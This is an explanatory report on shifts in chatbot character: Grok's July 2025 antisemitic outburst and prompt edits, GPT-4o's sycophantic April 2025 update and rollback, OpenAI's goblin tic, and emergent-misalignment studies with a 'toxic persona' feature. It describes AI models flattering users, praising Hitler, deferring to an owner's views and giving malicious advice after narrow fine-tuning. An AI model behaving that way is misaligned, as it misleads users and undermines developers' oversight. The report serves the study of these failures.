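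Later events suggest that the line was not enough on its own to cause the outburst. xAI deleted it on 9 July but had restored similar wording by 12 July. The Decoder reported that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The prompt for Grok 4, which Musk launched on 9 July, also contained similar wording, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that it was still there after another round of corrections. The Decoder's later chronology of the edits lists no second outburst under these prompts.

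Any of three other changes could have suppressed any effect the line had. Grok 4 was a different network from Grok 3, xAI said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and the revised prompt instructed the bot not to engage directly when it detected attempts at manipulation. Still, a version of Grok had the line in its prompt and did not praise Hitler, so the line can have been at most one of several causes.

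### The dispute over prompt and training

xAI and its owner gave several explanations within a week. On 8 July the company posted that it was "training only truth-seeking" and could quickly update the model where training could be improved, a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. The statement of 12 July then described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. On the same day Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".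 He meant the network underneath the instructions, and he expected its next version to be much better.

The last two claims are compatible because they answer different questions. xAI was explaining what had changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk was explaining why editing the prompt did not give him the chatbot he wanted. He complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. Taken at face value, this means that his edits kept bringing out one of two characters the network had already learned well, and that the one he wanted was not easy to bring out. That would fit the persona selection model, but Musk was a frustrated owner with a motive to blame the training data.

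Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he doubted the prompt caused the episode and thought a change in training was more likely. He argued that a developer who wanted to prevent racist answers would do so in post-training, and that relying on one line of a system prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought Musk had a point about manipulation, but that manipulation did not account for all the pro-Nazi replies.

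Messing spoke before xAI released the appended instructions, and he was discussing the line in the public prompt. His scepticism about that line is still justified, but it applies less to the eleven appended instructions, which include an order to match the tone of users' posts.

The better evidence for xAI's version is that the fault appeared only in the Grok bot on X. The company said that no other service running on its models was affected, and users who tried Grok's private chat at the time reported nothing similar. If the same model was behaving normally elsewhere, the cause was probably something specific to the bot on X. xAI also says that after deleting the instructions, it replayed the threads that had triggered the worst answers and found the problem gone.

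That replay is the closest thing in this episode to a test of whether undoing the change restored Grok's old character, but only xAI saw it. By the time the public got Grok back, the company had deleted the instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, added a block on hate speech and launched a new model, so outsiders couldn't see whether deleting the instructions alone would have restored the old Grok.

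An earlier change in training could also have contributed. Musk had asked for politically incorrect training material in June, and xAI has not said what it improved before 4 July apart from the prompt. Fine-tuning on such material might have made extremist replies easier to elicit, possibly through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model broadly harmful. The company publishes little about how it trains Grok, so this remains a guess. Most plausibly, the restored instructions set off the outburst in a network that already produced extremist material too readily. The instruction to sound human and engaging did not contain the theory about Jewish surnames, which the network had learned from people.

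### Mirroring in ordinary replies

Grok occasionally copied its users' tone outside the 16 hours in July too, which makes the restored instructions a less obvious explanation. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Detoxify, software that scores text for insults, obscenity, threats and similar features, flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, and none of them as a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

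Three annotators read all 366 and found that toxic replies were rarely unprompted and tended to arise in two ways. Some users asked for a character, such as one who wanted a post about floods in Nepal translated with curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In other cases, Grok matched the user's tone. One user, who had asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, swore at the bot and used a slur. Grok swore a lot in its reply and gave a factual explanation of how heat affects muscle proteins.

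Migliarini and colleagues call this shallow alignment, because a request about style was enough to get past Grok's usual restraint. Their examples suggest that hostile users could change how Grok spoke more easily than what it would endorse. In the boiling-water reply, Grok changed its manner but was still willing to explain the facts. When a user in another thread asked how a cartoon heroine would deal with "jewish subversion", Grok kept to the cartoon and dismissed the phrase as conspiracy talk.

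The dataset is a poor guide to the July outburst. xAI had removed many of the worst posts, and the researchers sampled about half as many conversations in July as in most other months. Detoxify also counts a reply only if it scores above a high threshold, which a politely worded slander may not reach. The researchers counted no identity attacks in a period when Grok publicly praised Hitler, and they describe their rate as a lower bound.

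The collection also doesn't cover January 2026, when a different failure made the news. The New York Times' *Musk's Chatbot Flooded X With Millions of Sexualized Images in Days* (2026) reported estimates of its scale. A count of images is some evidence of which requests the system would carry out, but little evidence of whether its conversational character had shifted.

### Which opinions moved?

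The clearest evidence of what the prompt could do comes from an experiment the New York Times ran in 2025. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, and put system prompts that xAI had used on different dates before the questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. If the reporters used the same version of the model throughout, any consistent difference between dates must come from the prompts.

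When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the 16 May prompt declined to say without "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Under the 8 July prompt, it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Three days later, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and insisted that there were two.

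By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

This fits badly with Mahadevan's image of a dial. A single control for political incorrectness should push most answers in the same direction, and random exceptions would be unlikely to cluster by subject. The new instructions may have made Grok more outspoken in general, which would push each answer further towards the view the network already favoured on that subject. Or Grok's training may have tied its views on abortion and discrimination to ideas that distrust of the media didn't affect. The Times results don't distinguish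 between these explanations.

The shifts were also easy to reverse. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the MechaHitler posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI undid this within days. The timing of the first shift matches the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July, so that line probably affected Grok's stated opinions, whether or not it contributed to the antisemitism.

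The reporters ran the same questions on Unprompted Grok, a business product that lacks the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that the rightward slant came from the prompt and that Grok's trained default was fairly conventional. It also explains why xAI had to keep intervening. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates".

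A prompt could evidently change Grok's stance on a contested question overnight. The pattern of its answers across many questions was harder to control, since a general instruction moved them in opposite directions on different subjects. But survey questions do not measure tone, refusals or self-description, which changed most alarmingly on 8 July.

### Grok 4 looks itself up

Grok 4 also had trouble describing itself. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the meme about its predecessor, and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of this and a related fault. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said.

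Unlike in the earlier episodes, users could see what the model was doing, because Grok 4 displays its intermediate reasoning and searches. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) recounts that it searched X for posts by Musk containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that the model often consulted his positions, for example when asked whether to colonise Mars.

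The system prompt didn't tell Grok 4 to consult Musk's views, and it recommended sources representing all sides. Willison's explanation was that the model inferred whose views it should hold from information about who made it and who owned the company. The behavior varied with the topic and with small changes in wording. When asked whom "one" should support, Grok 4 drew on a range of sources and made comparison tables. It didn't consult Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

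In the July outburst, added text displaced the bot's usual behaviour, but in these searches Grok 4 lacked a settled identity and took one from whatever the search returned. Branwen had described a similar loop with Sydney, whose search results included accounts of how Sydney behaved. The name Grok 4 adopted came from an earlier failure by a different model.

xAI repaired both faults with more instructions. One new line required Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about itself and to "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the rule against searching in such cases.

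It is odd to tell a model to rely on the identity it already knows when it was searching because it had no answer. The instruction can stop the search without providing the missing answer. xAI seems to have recognised this in the case of Musk's opinions, since it promised in a comment in the published prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Until that fix arrived, a copy of Grok 4 with web access but without the new lines would presumably have kept looking itself up.

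## What changed in GPT-4o in April 2025, and what did the rollback restore?

xAI changed Grok mainly by rewriting its instructions. OpenAI changed GPT-4o by training it further, so the flattering ChatGPT of late April 2025 came from new weights. Before withdrawing those weights, OpenAI also tried to correct them with a new system prompt.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". His post appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

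Complaints began almost at once. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another proposed selling excrement on a stick. In a reply reproduced by Willison, ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and credited the user with "an incredible instinct" for absurdity. People shared these replies because they were ridiculous, so they show how far the flattery could go but not how common it was.

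OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The two prompts appear in Willison (2025), *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." It also called for natural conversation and "genuine curiosity". The replacement dropped the mirroring and instructed the model to be warm but honest: "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

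OpenAI confirmed that the old system message's line about the user's vibe was not the cause, though it had looked that way at first. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison noted reports that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. It closely resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's outburst that July, but ChatGPT had apparently used a line like this for some time without causing a comparable scandal.

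### OpenAI's two explanations

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An answer that pleases someone today may become tiresome or harmful after a month of similar ones.

OpenAI gave more detail in its second post, on 2 May. It had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

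OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with one of the changes left out, the equivalent of xAI's ablations on Grok's prompt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported, more simply and confidently, that OpenAI's teams had found that training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their account may reflect further work inside the company, or it may summarize the same hypothesis.

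The least certain part of the account is the role of memory, which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations when it answers a new message. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be training on them for the first time, since it had collected them for years. Yet in its first post, OpenAI described teaching models with this feedback as part of its normal method. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose training examples, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

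An invented example shows how a modest change in the rewards could have a large effect. Suppose training scores each answer by

total reward = w₁ × quality + w₂ × approval,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights given to the two signals. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model produces one candid answer and one flattering one.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
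|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Switching from the first pair of weights to the second makes the flattering answer score higher than the candid one, even though the answers are the same and quality still has more weight than approval. If the weights add up to 1, the flattering answer scores higher once the weight on approval passes 0.375.

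Past that point, training would switch from discouraging flattery to encouraging it on every prompt where the two signals conflicted in this way. OpenAI certainly uses more than two signals, and it has not published them or their weights.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidance on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that praised a bad business plan could pass both these and the offline evaluations.

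OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But thumbs-up ratings were now part of both the training and the test. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in a test that counted approval.

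The users in the A/B test may not have wanted flattery itself, because HH differed from its predecessor in other ways too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) isolated the trait better by prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual in some conversations. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, some of them after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 less enjoyable on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that people always prefer more flattery. People making a decision may also judge a chatbot differently from people chatting about their own ideas.

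OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" and some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times reports that a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are consistent only if the concern never reached the formal test reports. OpenAI released HH because its measurements were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

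The testers could notice the change because they read the answers as a whole and knew what ChatGPT was supposed to be like, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone liked one reply.

### How large was the change?

OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not set out to give the chatbot a new character. The update was one of a series. Since May 2024, the company had released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

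But each of those updates involved new post-training, and a change in character is not very surprising when the developer retrains the network and rewards different answers. OpenAI has not said how many conversations the training used or how far the weights moved, so we cannot compare the scale of the retraining with the size of the personality change.

OpenAI said the new version also encouraged impulsive actions, so the change affected values as well as manner. But OpenAI did not report any change in how the model described itself. Unlike Sydney and Grok, ChatGPT did not take a new name or claim a hidden identity. The reported failures look like a single tendency to please the user that appeared in many kinds of conversation.

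### Could a prompt have fixed it?

Between Sunday night and the end of the rollback, some users were talking to the new weights under the corrective prompt. This was a natural experiment on whether instructions could bring back a more candid character without retraining. OpenAI said the prompt quickly mitigated "much of the negative impact" but gave no figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the next main model, says that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training.

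Other experiments suggest that a prompt can change sycophancy a great deal, at least when it asks for more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot under its normal prompt was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. A few instructions to be more sycophantic increased the gap to 59 points. The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them were less sycophantic than the chatbots given those instructions.

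Asking for less sycophancy also works, but it has side effects. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages, such as by insisting on a false claim or citing personal experience. They gave separate scores for sticking to the evidence and for acknowledging the user's feelings. The models tended to drift towards agreement, and when instructed to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred less to users also tended to be less likely to revise an answer when there was good reason to.

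In its patch, OpenAI told ChatGPT to be warm as well as honest, perhaps to avoid this sort of overcorrection. Without measurements from those two days, nobody outside the company can tell whether the patch restored ChatGPT's judgement or mainly removed the most embarrassing compliments.

### What the rollback restored

The rollback reinstalled a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the latest increase in sycophancy but left an earlier one in place.

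The rollback restored the March weights, but not exactly the March chatbot. The GPT-5 report says that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production. If users found ChatGPT more candid after the rollback than it had been in early April, the new prompt might have been the reason.

After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It said that there might be ways to explore the idea metaphorically, but that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. Grok's answer began, "Nah, you're not a god." ChatGPT got the facts right but was still noticeably accommodating, which fits the reports about GG, though one exchange is very weak evidence. On 8 May, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was still asking *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025).

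OpenAI could restore the March version because it had kept a copy of the weights. The rollback therefore does not show that the altered character would have recovered. To test that, OpenAI would have had to keep training the altered model with the earlier reward signals, then measure how quickly flattery declined and whether it returned under pressure. If a short training run produced a lasting decline, that would suggest the old character was still easy to reach. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment.

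### Measurements before, during and after

To compare the versions properly, one would need to ask GPT-4o the same questions before the update, while it was live, and after the rollback. The available evidence covers them very unevenly.

| Version of GPT-4o | Evidence about sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Late 2024, through the API | Independent benchmark results |
| GG, from late March 2025 | Altman's admission and users' reports |
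| HH, from 24–25 April | Screenshots, testers' impressions and A/B results |
| GG with a new prompt, from 29 April | Informal tests such as CNN's |
| Most recent version in August 2025 | OpenAI's own score of 0.145 |

The independent results for late 2024 come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores personal advice for excessive protection of the user's self-image. ELEPHANT found sycophancy in models from several companies, including GPT-4o. One of the benchmark's authors told VentureBeat that the team had tested a version of GPT-4o from before the April update.

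Outsiders can no longer fill the gaps by testing later versions of GPT-4o themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the last dated copy of GPT-4o available to developers is from 20 November 2024. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave developers access to later ChatGPT versions, and it has not released a dated copy to replace it.

OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal, so the first result may partly reflect training towards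 the test. The figures from real traffic are more convincing, although OpenAI produced those too.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was "neutered" and had forgotten the rapport they had built with GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October 2025 he promised a new version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI evidently thought it could reduce warmth in one model and increase it in the next. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by the company's account, 0.1 per cent of users still used the model every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

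Sycophancy has also risen and fallen between versions of other companies' models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini and found mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise, which caused no public scandal, was statistically clear but small by the usual standards, and generation 3.0 was not reliably different from 2.0.

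The problem had not gone away by 2026. All the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison gave more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. This imbalance rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison used first replies to prepared messages, so it would miss the drift that Pulipaka and colleagues found over several turns.

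Scores from different tests are hard to combine because sycophancy may not be a single trait. *Syco-bench* measures whether a model takes the user's side in an argument, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user and plays along with delusions. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related. HH might have overpraised people's ideas much more than GG did but accepted delusions about as often, and a single score would hide that difference.

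### Did the update create the trait or amplify it?

*M-CARE* (2026), which presents AI model failures as medical case reports, attributes the problem to the update. According to its case report, GPT-4o was "not pathologically sycophantic" before April, and the update prioritised immediate user satisfaction over accuracy. However, the report relies on OpenAI's public statements, which contain no measurements of the earlier version.

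Most of the other evidence suggests that the update amplified an existing tendency. In March, before the update, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Its explanation that a reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check also assumes that the tendency was already there.

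How reinforcement learning works also supports this, because training can reward flattery only if the network already produces it sometimes. Over many rounds, though, small changes could add up to a style that the original network would almost never have produced, and it would then be hard to say whether training had amplified a trait or created one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in three smaller models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy gave up correct answers when a user objected, agreed with the user's opinions, and gave the kind of flattering advice that ELEPHANT measures. The models were already sycophantic before preference training, the stage usually blamed, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people preferred.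 After training on example answers alone, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92 per cent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The type of sycophancy matters because one type can increase during training while another decreases. SmolLM3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 71.4 per cent in the base model to 91.8 per cent after training on example answers, and stayed there after preference training. Its rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 65.9 per cent in the base model to 53.4 per cent after training on example answers and 48.0 per cent after preference training.

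These results make it likely that GPT-4o was somewhat sycophantic before anyone trained it on thumbs-up ratings. They are weaker evidence about the effect of those ratings, because the models studied have between 3 and 8 billion weights and their developers used prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI used the reactions of ChatGPT's own users. Later training could also make a difference. OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent during a final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference training.

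The April update most plausibly strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had. Under the persona selection model, rewarding the model for compliments would make the more flattering variants of the Assistant more likely, without requiring a wholly new character. This fits the continuity between GG and HH and the lack of any reported change in how the model described itself. It also suggests that ChatGPT's candour depended on OpenAI balancing its reward signals each time it retrained the model.

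## Can training one narrow habit change the whole character?

OpenAI never publicly established which of several changes had made GPT-4o so flattering. A year later, it traced a more trivial habit to one reward. *Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published on 29 April 2026, describes how its newer models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

### How a taste for goblins spread

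OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. "Goblin" was 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers than before the launch, and "gremlin" was 52 per cent more common. The increase did not look alarming. With GPT-5.4 both words became more common still, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated.

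ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt would account for some of this, but OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward signal for the Nerdy style. OpenAI later compared how the signal scored different answers to the same problems. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", which nobody had intended.

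The reward was meant for the Nerdy personality and applied only when its prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without the prompt. OpenAI tracked the words during training under both conditions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To take invented figures, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 4 to 8 in a hundred, the share of ordinary answers mentioning them might rise from 1 to 2 in a thousand, so ordinary users would still see few goblins.

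A habit trained into one selectable personality can spread to the others because they all share one set of weights. Reinforcement learning makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt by adjusting weights that the network also uses without that prompt. The word can then become more likely in other contexts too, unless training discourages it there.

Developers also reuse their models' answers as examples for later training, which creates a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often. Some of those answers then became training examples, and the model learned the habit again from them, without the reward. In the example answers for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

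OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction telling GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The line appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who liked the creatures. The instruction only suppressed the habit, which was still in the weights.

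All these figures come from OpenAI, and they concern a few words. OpenAI did not report whether other Nerdy traits, such as the enthusiasm for philosophy, had also spread. If they had not, the case would show that a phrase can spread between personalities, but it would be little evidence about whether a whole character can. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, distinguish such tics from sycophancy, which one can detect only by comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A chatbot that often mentions goblins can still correct its users' mistakes.

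However, training a model to change its tone can also affect how willing it is to tell people they are wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes mattered, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models also affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad, although their scores on standard benchmarks held up.

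### From insecure code to malice

Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a much larger jump in 2025, and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in the training examples.

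To check whether any fine-tuning could wear away a model's good behaviour, the researchers trained on closely matched examples without the bad behaviour. The broad misalignment did not appear. In another control, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for educational purposes, and the misalignment did not appear in their tests there either.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that broad misalignment can arise without training on code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car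 advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

In these experiments the model might have just copied a malicious tone from the example answers, which another model had written. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated some of them using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A reward is a number and has no tone to copy, but rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This method is closer to commercial training, which also relies on rewards, although no developer would deliberately reward bad advice.

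### Why it mattered that the user had asked

Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, so under the persona selection model, training on such an example makes those characters more likely. If the user requested the flaws, a helpful and honest assistant would supply them about as readily as a malicious one, so the same code is weak evidence of which character wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

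Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general technique. They added a system prompt calling for the unwanted trait to each fine-tuning example, then left it out when they tested the model. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested, often still in capitals. Because the prompt already led the model to answer in Spanish, training did less to make Spanish its default.

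The same method worked on insecure code. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the misalignment elsewhere, while the model still learned to write insecure code. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention flaws gave no protection.

Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment from harmless examples. A model trained to state odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, became more misaligned on unrelated questions, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. The prompt about malice reduced this misalignment as well. They suggest that the model associated the odd tastes with ill will. That explanation is a guess, but the result is evidence that a model can learn malice from examples that aren't malicious.

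Inoculation has limits. A concurrent Anthropic study found that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakened the protection. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models with a short system prompt about the security of the code the models wrote. Dubiński and colleagues returned to the educational control from the original experiment and found that GPT-4.1 was affected after all, showing significant misalignment when a test question said that the task was for educational purposes. The model had learned to behave badly in that setting, which the original tests had not included.

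### A toxic persona inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training text and obtained 2.1 million features.

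They compared the features' average activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and took the 1,000 that had increased most. To find out which of these caused misalignment, they used steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model writes. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

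Wang and colleagues called one feature the "toxic persona" feature. The pre-training passages that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally dubious characters, and jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona also activated it. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity increased more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one.

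Because the feature comes from pre-training text, the 6,000 examples probably made an existing villain character more active rather than creating one from nothing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support this with a broader replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found comparable features in four models with public weights, and steering with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

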